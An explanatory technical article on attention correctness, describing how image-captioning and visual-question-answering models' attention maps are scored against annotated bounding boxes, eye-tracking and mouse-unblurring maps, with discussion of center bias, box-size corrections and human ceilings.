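# Attention correctness: scoring a model's attention against annotated regions and human gaze

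## Attention maps, gaze maps and annotated regions

Many neural networks that work with images compute a set of weights over the parts of a picture for each word they produce, and people often read those weights as a record of where the network "looked". Attention correctness is the share of the weight that falls inside the region people have marked as the right one. If a network produces the word "dog" with 70 percent of its weight inside the box around the dog, the score is 0.7. Liu, Mao and colleagues defined the score for networks that write captions in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2016).

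For the original score, Liu and colleagues compared a model's attention with boxes that annotators had drawn around objects, and they used no gaze data. Later researchers introduced eye tracking, mostly to test whether a model's attention resembles a person's, and they used other scores. In both cases, researchers compare a grid of numbers from a model with a picture of what people marked or looked at, and the choices they make about each can change the result.

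### How a captioning model produces an attention map

Liu and colleagues scored the captioning model that Xu, Ba and colleagues described in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015). A convolutional network, already trained to classify photographs, turns an image of 224×224 pixels into a 14×14 grid of 196 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers that encode what that part of the image contains. A second network, an LSTM, which carries a memory from word to word, then writes the caption one word at a time.

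Before each word, a small network gives every cell *i* a score *e*ᵢ, computed from the cell's 512 numbers and the current state of the LSTM. The score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*₁₉₆))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. For example, if there were four cells instead of 196, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights would be 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The model multiplies each cell's numbers by the cell's weight and adds the results. It then uses this weighted sum, together with the LSTM's state and the previous word, to predict the next word. The method is called soft attention because every cell contributes something. The 196 weights, arranged on the grid, form the attention map for that word. The LSTM's state changes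 as the caption grows, so a ten-word caption has ten maps.

The weights sum to 1 for every word, so "of" gets a full map just as "dog" does, although no part of the picture corresponds to "of". The model learned its weights only by training to predict captions, with no labels showing where the dog was.

Xu and colleagues did constrain the maps directly in one way, with a training penalty that pushes the total weight each cell receives over the whole caption toward 1. A ten-word caption has only 10 units of weight to spread over 196 cells, so the totals cannot all reach 1, and the penalty is smallest when every cell gets the same total of about 0.05. The penalty therefore encouraged the model to spread its attention over the whole picture, including the background. Xu and colleagues kept it because it improved the captions.

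The grid also locates attention only approximately. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels but draws information from a larger area that overlaps heavily with those of its neighbors. A cell just outside the dog's box may well encode part of the dog, but a strict count of the weight inside the box treats it as a miss. For display, Xu and colleagues enlarged the maps by a factor of sixteen and blurred them, then judged by eye that they matched human intuition. Liu and colleagues wanted to replace that judgment with a numerical measure.

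### Transformers: many maps for one word

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps the softmax but computes the scores differently. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for translating text. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the word it is producing, and another list called a key for each position in the input. A position's score is the dot product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different learned queries and keys, and each parallel copy is called a head. The original transformer had eight heads in each of six layers, so it produced 48 separate sets of weights over the source sentence for every word of the translation. Vaswani and colleagues observed that the heads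 had clearly learned different tasks.

When the input is a picture cut into patches, each of those sets of weights is an attention map. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained captioning models of both designs on the same 14×14 grid. The LSTM models produce one map per word, while the transformers, which have four layers of eight heads, produce 32 per word.

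Larger models produce even more maps. Qwen3-VL-8B, a current image-and-text model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 maps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) picked out just 100 of those heads, whose attention follows the region the model is describing. The softmax in such a model also runs over the text, so the weights on the image sum to less than 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 hides how little some heads attend to the image.

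"The model's attention" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a head or averages over several. Christian and colleagues averaged each head's maps over all the words of the caption, then chose the head that best matched human gaze. Averaging over words makes sense here because an eye tracker also collects gaze over a whole viewing. It would ruin a comparison with boxes, though, because it mixes the map for "dog" with the map for "grass".

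### What a box records

The boxes in the 2016 study come from Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs. Annotators identified the noun phrases in each caption and marked the corresponding part of the image with a bounding box. Other collections have masks, which follow an object's outline. COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, has masks for 80 object classes, and Liu and colleagues used them to train a model but not to compute the score. They scored only noun phrases because they considered the right region for a preposition or an article ambiguous and meaningless.

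A box marks where the named thing is. Every pixel inside it counts the same, including the background in its corners, and nothing outside it counts, even a leash or food bowl that would help anyone recognize a blurry dog. The box's size also affects the score, because a map that attends equally everywhere scores the box's share of the image. If the box fills half the image, that map scores 0.5.

### What an eye tracker records

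When people look at a picture, their eyes jump from point to point in movements called saccades and rest between jumps in pauses called fixations. An eye tracker samples the direction of gaze hundreds or thousands of times a second, and software then separates the saccades from the fixations. In *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (Mairon and Ben-Shahar, 2025), the tracker took 500 samples a second, and a movement counted as a saccade when it passed thresholds for speed (30 degrees per second) and acceleration. Everything else counted as part of a fixation.

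*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) reports that a person makes four to six fixations in a two-second viewing. To turn these into a gaze map, researchers replace each fixation point with a soft round blob (a Gaussian blur), add up the blobs, and usually pool several viewers. The blob is usually one degree of visual angle wide, which is about 35 pixels in the data Bylinskii and colleagues used. One degree is roughly the area a person sees sharply during a fixation, and it also allows for the tracker's measurement error. Methods vary. Christian and colleagues weighted each fixation by how long it lasted, and for *HumanVQA* (2026) researchers recorded gaze by webcam and averaged the maps of three to five people per image. Bylinskii and colleagues also found that histogram intersection, a score for how far two maps overlap,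 drops sharply when the model's map has a different blur from the human one, even if both peak in the same place.

A gaze map records where people searched as well as what they found. Someone asked for the color of an umbrella may look at two faces and a shop sign before finding it. All of those fixations go into the gaze map, but an annotator would box only the umbrella. Christian and colleagues point out that people sample a scene to discover what is worth describing, whereas their captioning models process all 196 cells at once. They suspect that this difference favors diffuse attention maps, which happen to cover the places where people were only searching.

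Vision scientists use gaze maps mainly to test saliency models, which predict where people look in an image, usually without information about the viewer's task. Classic saliency models measure contrast. The Itti-Koch model marks places that differ from their immediate surroundings in brightness, color or orientation, and GBVS (graph-based visual saliency) marks places that differ from the rest of the image. Newer models are deep networks trained on human data. Studies of model attention have borrowed this field's metrics and also use saliency models as baselines, because a captioning model whose attention predicts gaze no better than a contrast detector gives little evidence that it selects regions as people do.

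### Mice in place of eyes

Eye tracking in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so many studies track the mouse instead, for instance by showing people a blurred picture that they sharpen by moving the cursor. Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues examined this substitute in *Saliency Revisited* (2017), using 700 photographs with eye tracking from 15 people and mouse tracking from about 46 people in a laboratory and at least 86 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks.

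Mouse users agreed less with one another than eye-tracked viewers did. Tavakoli and colleagues compared each person's map with the map of everyone else, and the average histogram intersection (0 for no overlap, 1 for identical maps) was 0.54 for eye tracking and 0.43 for online mouse tracking. The two methods gave similar overall profiles across categories of content, with a correlation of 0.94. However, eye-tracked viewers favored faces over moving things, while mouse users favored moving things over faces. Viewers also attended more to text, and mouse users more to things one could taste, smell or touch. The two methods agreed least in the background.

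Adding more mouse users does not close the gap between mouse-tracking and eye-tracking maps. Tavakoli and colleagues report that even 90 mouse users could not reproduce the eye-tracking map as well as 15 eye-tracked viewers. This comparison favors the eye-tracked viewers, because the map came from those same 15 people. The study also found that adding mouse users beyond 40 or 50 brought no useful gain. This result is firmer, and it means the remaining difference is not just noise that averaging over more users would remove.

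This matters more for ranking saliency models than for training them. A model trained on mouse data predicted eye fixations almost as well as the same model trained on eye data. Tavakoli and colleagues ranked eight saliency models by eye tracking on two different sets of images, and the two rankings correlated at 0.95. On a single set of images, the rankings by eye tracking and by mouse correlated at only 0.73, and GBVS moved from fifth place to second. With only eight models, a few swaps account for the lower correlation, but Tavakoli and colleagues advise against comparing models on mouse data alone.

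### Center bias

People tend to look at the middle of pictures, whatever the pictures show. This is partly because photographers tend to put their subject there, but Mairon and Ben-Shahar note that the bias persists even in images whose visual features lie toward the edges. To test whether viewers were simply looking straight ahead at the screen, they showed twenty students 360 photographs at varying distances to the left or right of a marker, which itself moved around the display. The first few fixations still gathered near the center of the photograph, wherever it was. The strength of the bias varies considerably among people and scenes, according to *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias*, and no proposed explanation fully accounts for it.

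Center bias makes models harder to score, because a map can match human gaze without depending on the image at all. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, wrote that the bias "contaminates" the evaluation of attention models. Annotated boxes have the same weakness wherever photographers centered their subjects. For example, a fixed map that puts 60 percent of its weight on the middle quarter of every picture scores 0.60 for any object whose box is that middle quarter, while a uniform map scores 0.25.

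The usual safeguard is to score a center prior, a fixed map that peaks in the middle, alongside the model. Bylinskii and colleagues did this on 300 images with 39 viewers each. Their figures include normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), which is the average value of a map at the points people fixated, after the map is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so chance is 0.

| What predicts the fixations | NSS | Pearson correlation | Histogram intersection |
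|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of viewers (extrapolated) | 3.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One other viewer | 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Center prior | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

One person's gaze predicts other people's gaze much better than the center prior does when measured by NSS and correlation, but worse when measured by histogram intersection. Histogram intersection heavily penalizes a map for missing places where others looked, and a single viewer with five fixations misses many of them.

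### The human ceiling

One viewer's map scores far below the top row of the table, and it would be odd to expect a model to match people's maps better than they match each other's. Studies therefore often report a model's score as a percentage of a human ceiling, which is the score that one person's or group's map gets against another's. Christian and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order in which each map ranks locations from most to least attended. The average correlation between two people's gaze maps was 0.248 among 22 people who described 200 photographs, and 0.272 among 27 others who had to say what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

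These ceilings are low, and they depend on whether individuals or group averages are compared. Two individuals agree less than two group averages do, because averaging removes each person's stray glances. For the same reason, a ceiling built from pairs of individuals is not a strict limit, since a smooth map of where people generally look can predict a given viewer better than another single viewer can. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the center prior was the average gaze map from all the other images. Without using the image in question, it reached a correlation of 0.233 with the gaze of people describing a scene, which was 94 percent of the ceiling. When people had to report someone else's attention, the center prior reached only 74 percent of the ceiling, while a plain mask over every person in the photograph reached 98 percent.

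## The first attention correctness score: captions and annotated boxes

Liu and colleagues score one word at a time. They enlarge the word's attention map from 14×14 cells to 224×224 pixels, because the edges of an annotated box rarely coincide with the edges of the cells. Each cell becomes a block of 256 pixels, which multiplies the total weight by about 256, so they rescale the map to sum to 1 again. Then they add up the weight inside the box:

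AC(*y*) = Σ α̂ᵢ, summed over all pixels *i* in *R*

Here *y* is the word, *R* is its ground-truth region and α̂ is the enlarged, rescaled map. Liu and colleagues illustrate the sum with a map of 16 cells. The box covers four of them, two in the top row and the two directly below, so the uniform baseline is 0.25. The word's attention correctness is the sum of the weights in those cells, 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.54. The two cells just to the right of the box hold 0.12 and 0.08, so if the annotator had drawn the box one column wider on that side, the same map would have scored 0.74 against a baseline of 0.375. The score doesn't depend on how the weight is arranged inside the box, so a map with 0.54 on one of the four cells and zero on the other three would also score 0.54.

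### Phrases and the effect of taking a maximum

Annotators attached boxes to phrases, but the model produces one attention map per word, so a phrase such as "a group of people" has four maps. Liu and colleagues give the phrase the highest of its words' scores. They reason that the map for a word like "of" is ambiguous and should not count against the model.

Taking the maximum raises the score even when the maps carry no information about the phrase. Suppose a box fills a quarter of the picture, and each word's map randomly puts either 0.15 or 0.35 of its weight inside the box, with equal probability. The score for a single word then averages 0.25, the same as the uniform baseline. The higher score of two words averages 0.30, and the highest of four averages 0.34. The uniform baseline stays at 0.25 because its map is the same for every word.

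The lift is probably smaller in practice, since neighboring words are likely to have similar maps. Liu and colleagues say that averaging over the words instead did not change their main conclusion, though they give no figures. The problem mostly affects the comparison with the uniform baseline, because taking the maximum raises both scores when they compare two trained models.

### Where the boxes come from

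*Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) added 275,775 boxes to 31,783 photographs that already had five captions each. Software split the captions into noun phrases averaging 2.35 words. Paid online workers then grouped the phrases that referred to the same thing, decided whether each group needed a box, drew the boxes one at a time and checked each other's work. When a phrase referred to several people or objects, they drew a separate box around each if they could tell them apart, and a single box around a crowd. About 59 percent of the groups of phrases had one box, 20 percent had several and 21 percent had none, for instance because the phrase named the whole scene ("the park") or something that is not a physical object ("a trick").

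Plummer and colleagues estimate that around 8 percent of the images contain an error, usually because the software split a phrase wrongly or the workers grouped phrases that did not belong together. Overlap between boxes is a bigger problem for scoring attention. Almost half the boxes (49.2 percent) lie completely inside another annotated box, as a shirt's box may lie inside its wearer's. A map centered on a man's chest can therefore score well for both "a man" and "a blue shirt", so a model that attended to the man throughout the caption would also get credit for the shirt.

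Many of the named things are also large. Plummer and colleagues tested programs that search for the box belonging to a phrase. They counted an answer as correct if the area shared by the chosen box and the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Choosing the largest candidate box for every phrase was correct 24 percent of the time.

### Training attention on the boxes

Liu and colleagues scored two versions of the captioning model. The "implicit" version is the model of Xu and colleagues, trained on captions alone. For the "supervised" version they added attention supervision, a second training loss that pushes each map toward the annotated region. They first build a target map β, which gives equal weight to everything inside the box and none to anything outside. The loss for a word is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's map:

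*L* = −Σ βᵢ log αᵢ, summed over the 196 cells

Words without a region, such as "is", add nothing to the attention loss. The total training loss is the usual caption loss plus λ times the attention loss, where the constant λ sets how much the attention loss counts.

The loss and the score reward different maps. For a box of four cells, the target gives each cell 0.25. A map that matches it exactly has an attention correctness of 1 and a loss of 1.39, the lowest possible. A map with 0.97 on one of the four cells and 0.01 on each of the others also has an attention correctness of 1, but its loss is 3.46. If a map puts half its weight in the box and spreads that half evenly, its loss is 2.08. The training therefore favors an even map that is half outside the box over a concentrated map entirely inside it, which is the wrong incentive for someone who wants the model to attend to a dog's head when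 it writes "dog".

Liu and colleagues call this strong supervision, because annotators had linked each phrase to its box. Such links are expensive, so they also tried weak supervision on COCO, whose masks are labeled with classes like "person" and "spoon" but not linked to the captions. They matched nouns to classes using word2vec, which learns from a large body of text to represent words used in similar ways by similar lists of numbers. If the similarity between a noun and a class name exceeded one third, they used the regions of that class as the noun's target, weighted by the similarity.

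This works for "boy", which matches "person". But in a picture of a girl and a woman, both words match "person", so each gets both people as its target. "Kitchen" matched "spoon", so the model would have learned to attend to the spoon when writing "kitchen". Liu and colleagues fixed such cases by making a list of scene words and setting their target to the whole image.

### Forced and generated captions

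The model's own caption may contain phrases that no annotator has linked to a box. Liu and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, using 1,000 test images from Flickr30k.

The first test forced the model to produce the human captions by feeding it the correct word at each step instead of its own. This yielded 14,566 noun phrases. The second test let the model write its own captions and scored only phrases that matched, word for word, a phrase in a human caption of the same image. If the model writes "a dog jumping over a hurdle" and a person wrote "a cat jumping over a hurdle", only "a hurdle" counts. This left 909 phrases for the implicit model and 901 for the supervised one, or about one per image. Both tests excluded phrases without a box, as well as phrases whose box filled the image, because any attention map scores 1 on a box that size.

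| Captions | Uniform baseline | Implicit attention | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 0.321 | 0.384 | 0.433 |
| Generated | 0.400 (implicit), 0.397 (supervised) | 0.520 | 0.579 |

With forced captions, the implicit model beats the uniform baseline by just 6 points out of 100. Some of that gain may come from taking the maximum and some from center bias, which can't be ruled out because Liu and colleagues did not score a center prior. The supervised model scores another 5 points higher, as expected for a model trained on the same kind of boxes that the test uses.

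Forcing the caption also makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with finding objects. In the equations of Xu and colleagues, the map for a word comes from the LSTM's state at the previous step, which includes the caption only up to two words before that word. The map for "hurdle" in "over a hurdle" is therefore computed after the model receives "over" but before it receives "a". To score well, the model has to predict what the human caption will mention next. If the model was about to write "a fence", its map may lie exactly on the fence and still score 0 for "hurdle".

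When the model writes its own caption, the attention map has helped to choose each word, so the map and the word are more likely to agree. The matching also removes most of the failures. For example, a model that mistakes a hurdle for a fence gets no score for the hurdle, because the phrase never matches. The boxes for matched phrases are also larger, filling 40 percent of the image on average, compared with 32 percent for the forced captions.

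### Correcting for the size of the box

To see how much box size matters, Liu and colleagues divided the phrases that both models had matched into three equal groups by size. The last two columns below are calculated from their group averages, and could differ somewhat from averages taken phrase by phrase.

| Box size | Uniform baseline | Implicit | Supervised | Implicit ÷ baseline | Implicit: share of possible gain |
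|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.368 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.612 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Large | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.826 | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The raw score mostly reflects box size. Implicit attention scores very high on large boxes and low on small ones, but even a uniform map scores 0.736 on the large boxes.

One way to correct for this is to divide the score by the baseline, which gives the ratio of the weight the box received to the weight a uniform map would give it. By this measure, the implicit model does best on small boxes, with 2.1, and barely beats a uniform map on large ones, with 1.1. But even a perfect map would score only 1.4 on large boxes, compared with 8.4 on small ones.

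Another correction is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), the share of the possible gain that the model achieved. A uniform map gets 0 and a perfect map gets 1, whatever the size of the box. By this measure the order reverses, and the implicit model does best on large boxes (0.29) and worst on small ones (0.15).

Which correction is right depends on how the attention is distributed. Suppose a model puts a share *q* of its weight in the box and spreads the rest evenly over the whole image. Its score is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × baseline, and the second correction returns exactly *q*. Now suppose instead that every pixel inside the box gets *k* times as much weight as every pixel outside. In that case the quantity to recover is

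*k* = [score / (1 − score)] ÷ [baseline / (1 − baseline)]

which comes to 2.4 for small boxes, 1.9 for medium and 1.5 for large. On the first assumption the implicit model locates large things best, and on the second it locates small things best. The averages fit both, and only the individual maps could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The benefit of supervision does not depend on the correction. Supervision helped most on small boxes, adding 0.12 to the raw score, compared with 0.07 for medium boxes and 0.01 for large ones. As shares of the possible gain, these improvements are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.05. Liu and colleagues consider the gain on small boxes more informative, because locating a small object is stronger evidence that a model has understood the image.

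Scores for individual phrases vary widely. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning (Supplementary Material)* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2017) lists 119 phrases with both models' scores. The implicit model scores 0.99 for "a crowd" and 0.05 for "sunglasses", and its scores for "a man" range from 0.03 to 0.98. Supervision raised the score for 96 of the 119 phrases and lowered it for 22. All 22 had started above 0.5, where there was less room to improve.

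After the same correction, the implicit and supervised models achieve 0.09 and 0.16 of the possible gain with forced captions, and 0.20 and 0.30 with generated captions. Larger boxes therefore explain only part of the higher scores for generated captions. The rest presumably comes from matching only the phrases that the model got right.

### Attention correctness and caption quality

Liu and colleagues also tested whether better attention improves captions, mainly using BLEU-4, which rates a caption from 0 to 100 by how many of its word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in people's captions of the same image. Strong supervision raised BLEU-4 on Flickr30k from 20.1 to 21.0, and weak supervision raised it on COCO from 26.9 to 27.6. METEOR, a similar score, rose by 0.11 on Flickr30k and 0.32 on COCO.

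These gains of 0.9 and 0.7 from supervision are smaller than the gains from details of implementation. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the model of Xu and colleagues without supervision, it scored 1.0 points higher on Flickr30k and 2.6 points higher on COCO than Xu and colleagues had reported. Liu and colleagues give one score per model and do not estimate how much it would vary if they retrained the model. But supervision raised the scores on both datasets and both measures, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance alone.

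Liu and colleagues then looked for a link between attention correctness and caption quality within a single model. They took the images for which the implicit model had at least one matched phrase and divided them into three equal groups by attention correctness. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the high group, 26.1 in the middle and 25.4 in the low group. They conclude that "higher attention correctness means better captioning performance".

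However, they grouped the images by raw score, which depends heavily on box size. The high group must therefore contain many pictures with one large subject, and these may simply be easier to caption.

There is some evidence that they are. Jas and Parikh (2015), in *Image Specificity*, collected five descriptions of each of 888 images and had other people rate how similar the descriptions were. Descriptions were more similar when the objects in the image were larger (the rank correlation with median object area was 0.16). The number of objects made no difference. BLEU-4 should be higher for images that people describe similarly, because a model that writes the obvious caption will match several human ones. But a correlation of 0.16 is weak and would probably not produce a difference of 2.7 points on its own.

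Evidence on simple images is mixed. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016), a study of how captioning models choose among possible sentences, compares 5,000 COCO images by predicted difficulty, meaning how long a person would need to find something in them. It reports caption quality using SPICE, a score based on the objects and relations that a caption mentions. With the standard method of generating captions, a model scored 17.28 on simple images, 15.95 on average ones and 16.39 on complex ones. Simple images got the best captions, as the explanation requires, but quality did not fall steadily as difficulty increased.

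The matching has a larger effect on BLEU-4 than attention correctness does. Even the low group scored 25.4, while the same model scored 20.1 on the whole test set. An image enters the comparison only if its caption shares a complete noun phrase with a human caption. Shared phrases also raise BLEU-4, so the worst captions are missing from all three groups.

Large subjects plausibly explain at least part of the link. Grouping the images by a score corrected for area, or comparing only images with boxes of similar size, would show how much of the link remains. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) later compared a captioning model's attention with eye tracking and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the model's agreement with human gaze and the quality of its captions.

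### Areas of Attention

Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning*, used attention correctness to compare a new model with the two that Liu and colleagues had tested. Xu and colleagues' model computes the attention first and then the word. The new model instead scores every pairing of a word with a region, combining how well the word fits the sentence so far, how well the region's appearance fits the word, and how relevant the region is at this point in the sentence. A softmax over all the pairs turns these scores into probabilities. Adding up a word's probabilities over all regions gives the probability that it comes next, and adding up a region's probabilities over all words gives its attention weight.

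The regions differ too. In the scored version, a small network moves and reshapes a set of boxes to suit each image. The model learned all this from captions alone, without any annotated boxes.

| Model | Forced captions | Generated captions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, implicit | 0.384 | 0.520 |
| Liu and colleagues, supervised | 0.433 | 0.579 |
| Pedersoli and colleagues, trained on Flickr30k | 0.402 | 0.611 |
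| Pedersoli and colleagues, trained on COCO | 0.424 | 0.685 |

Forced captions give the fairer comparison, because every model has to produce the same phrases. With them, the version trained on Flickr30k beats the implicit model by less than 2 points and scores below the supervised one. With generated captions, both versions beat even the supervised model, and Pedersoli and colleagues call the difference significant.

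That second result is hard to interpret because each model is scored on the phrases it got right. Pedersoli and colleagues report neither the number of matched phrases nor the uniform baseline for those phrases. The baseline for the supervised model was 0.397. If the phrases matched by the Flickr30k version had boxes that filled about 44 percent of the image on average, which a slightly different mix of phrases could produce, its score of 0.611 would represent the same share of the possible gain as the supervised model's 0.579. For the version trained on COCO, the boxes would have to fill about 55 percent, so its lead is harder to explain by box size alone.

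The later captioning studies *Distributed Attention for Grounded Image Captioning* (2021) and *Prophet Attention* (2022) report F1_all on Flickr30k Entities. This score counts an object as correct only if the model writes the right word and picks a box that sufficiently overlaps the annotated one. Because F1 includes recall, a model loses credit for annotated objects it never mentions. Such omissions are common, and in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (2019), both models tested produced only about 45 percent of the annotated object words. However, F1_all evaluates only a single predicted box and ignores how much of the attention fell elsewhere.

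## Rank correlation with people who unblur images: VQA-HAT

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question, and the part of the picture that matters depends on the question. A box around a dog is the same for every question, so Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected a separate map of human attention for each one. For one photograph, people picked out the floor when the question was "What type is the surface?" and a player and a racket when it was "Which game is being played?"

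Das and colleagues published these maps as VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention") and compared them with the attention of two VQA models. To collect the maps without an eye tracker, they showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a blurred picture and had them sharpen parts of it by dragging the mouse. Each stroke over the same place sharpened it further, so the maps record degrees of attention. The blurred picture gave workers a rough idea of the scene, which helped them choose where to sharpen.

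### Three ways to unblur a picture

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task:

- **Blurred picture, no answer.** Workers sharpened the picture until they could answer the question, then typed their answer. They often stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third.
- **Blurred picture with the answer.** Workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. Knowing that there were three players, they kept looking until they had found all three.
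- **Blurred and original pictures with the answer.** Workers also saw the sharp original. They had to imagine what a person without it would need, which Das and colleagues describe as counterintuitive.

To choose among them, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened pictures to new people and had them answer the questions.

| What the new people saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 80.0 |
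| Sharpened by workers who knew the answer | 78.7 |
| Sharpened by workers who did not know the answer | 75.2 |
| Sharpened by workers who knew the answer and saw the original | 71.2 |

The workers given the most information, both the answer and the original image, produced the least useful pictures. Das and colleagues chose the version that showed workers the answer but not the original image, which lowered the new participants' accuracy by only 1.3 points.

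This test shows that the sharpened regions contained enough to answer most questions, but not that they contained little else. A worker who sharpened the entire picture would also have passed. Das and colleagues rely on Mechanical Turk's pay, which rewards workers for finishing quickly, to prevent that. They also don't report how accurately people answer from the blurred picture alone. People can probably answer some questions from the blur or by guessing, and in those cases a correct answer from the new people is little evidence of the map's quality.

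The full dataset covers 58,475 of the 248,349 question-image pairs in the VQA training set and 1,374 of the 121,512 pairs in its validation set. About 800 workers produced it. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation pair so they could also measure how well people agree.

### From two maps to one number

A map in VQA-HAT has no outline, so there is no obvious region in which to add up a model's attention. Das and colleagues used rank correlation instead, partly because it ignores how sharply a model concentrates its weights. They scaled the human map and the model's map to 14×14 cells, ranked the 196 cells of each from most to least attended, and correlated the two lists of ranks. When no cells tie, the correlation is

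ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of cell *i*, and *n* is the number of cells. For example, suppose a picture has four cells. The human map gives them 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the model gives them 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model's are 2, 1, 4, 3. Every cell is off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

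Workers leave much of a picture untouched, and the untouched cells all have the same value, so they have no order. A sorting program might leave them in their stored order, such as top left to bottom right, which would raise or lower a model's score by accident. Das and colleagues avoided this by adding random noise of around 10⁻¹⁴ to the human maps, which puts the untouched cells in a random order but is far too small to reorder cells that differ. They did this three times and averaged the results.

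The random order removes the accident but lowers the scores. Suppose the human map of four cells is 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the model ranks the cells 1, 2, 3, 4. Half the time the noise puts the two blank cells in the model's order and the correlation is 1. Otherwise it swaps them and the correlation is 0.8. The average is 0.9, although the model's ranking is fully consistent with the human map.

With 196 cells, the highest average score any map can reach is about 1 − *b*³, where *b* is the blank share of the human map.

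| Share of the human map that is blank | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.27 |

If each map gets its own noise, the same limit applies to two people who sharpen the same cells by the same amounts. The average agreement of 0.623 that Das and colleagues found between people then implies that the maps were, on average, at most about 72 percent blank.

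The noise also lowers the human ceiling more than it lowers the models' scores. A model's map rarely has ties, so only one map has a random part when a model is compared with a person, whereas both do when two people are compared. If half of each human map is blank, the noise lowers a model's score by about 6 percent and the score between two people by about 12 percent, compared with the more common method of giving all tied cells their average rank. The published scores therefore somewhat understate how far the models are from human agreement.

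### The models score below a saliency model

Das and colleagues tested two models that learned where to attend only from training to answer questions. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN-2) applies attention to the picture twice in a row. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt) computes separate attention maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. It was the top entry at the time in the VQA Challenge, a public competition.

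They also tested a saliency model that does not receive the question. Judd, Ehinger and colleagues trained it in *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look*, using the gaze of 15 people who freely viewed 1,003 photographs for three seconds each. The model combines color and contrast with detectors for faces, people, cars and the horizon.

The last column of the table leaves out every human map that correlates positively with the center of the picture.

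| Compared with the human maps | All maps | Without center-leaning maps |
|---|---|---|
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Synthetic center map | 0.458 | 0 or below |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

On the full set, the best VQA model reaches 42 percent of the human ceiling, and the saliency model reaches 80 percent. Das and colleagues conclude that the VQA models "do not seem to be 'looking' at the same regions as humans". Later models have not necessarily come closer. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports correlations of about −0.20 on VQA-HAT for two of them. However, *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that a network trained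 on the human maps exceeded the human ceiling, with a correlation of 0.668.

Das and colleagues also suggest that attention becomes slightly more human-like as models become more accurate. They base this on two models, HieCoAtt, which answers 62.1 percent of questions correctly, and SAN-2, which answers 58.9 percent. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) repeats this as a general finding. But HieCoAtt's rank correlation is only 0.015 higher than SAN-2's, and that gain depends on which HieCoAtt map is used. The map computed from words scores slightly below SAN-2.

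### Removing the center

The synthetic center map ignores both the picture and the question, yet it scores far above every VQA model. Das and colleagues suggest that people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about prominent things in the middle.

The saliency model benefits from this directly. Judd and colleagues found that 40 percent of fixations fell in the central 11 percent of the picture, so they included each pixel's distance from the center as one of the model's inputs. In their tests, that distance alone predicted fixations as well as all the other inputs together. It makes sense, then, that the model's maps correlate at 0.877 with the synthetic center map and that the model beats the center map by only 0.039 on VQA-HAT.

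To control for center bias, Das and colleagues discarded the human maps that correlated positively with the center map and scored the models on the rest. The saliency model's correlation fell below zero, while HieCoAtt's map for the whole question still scored 0.114. They conclude that, once center bias is discounted, VQA models' attention resembles human attention more than saliency does.

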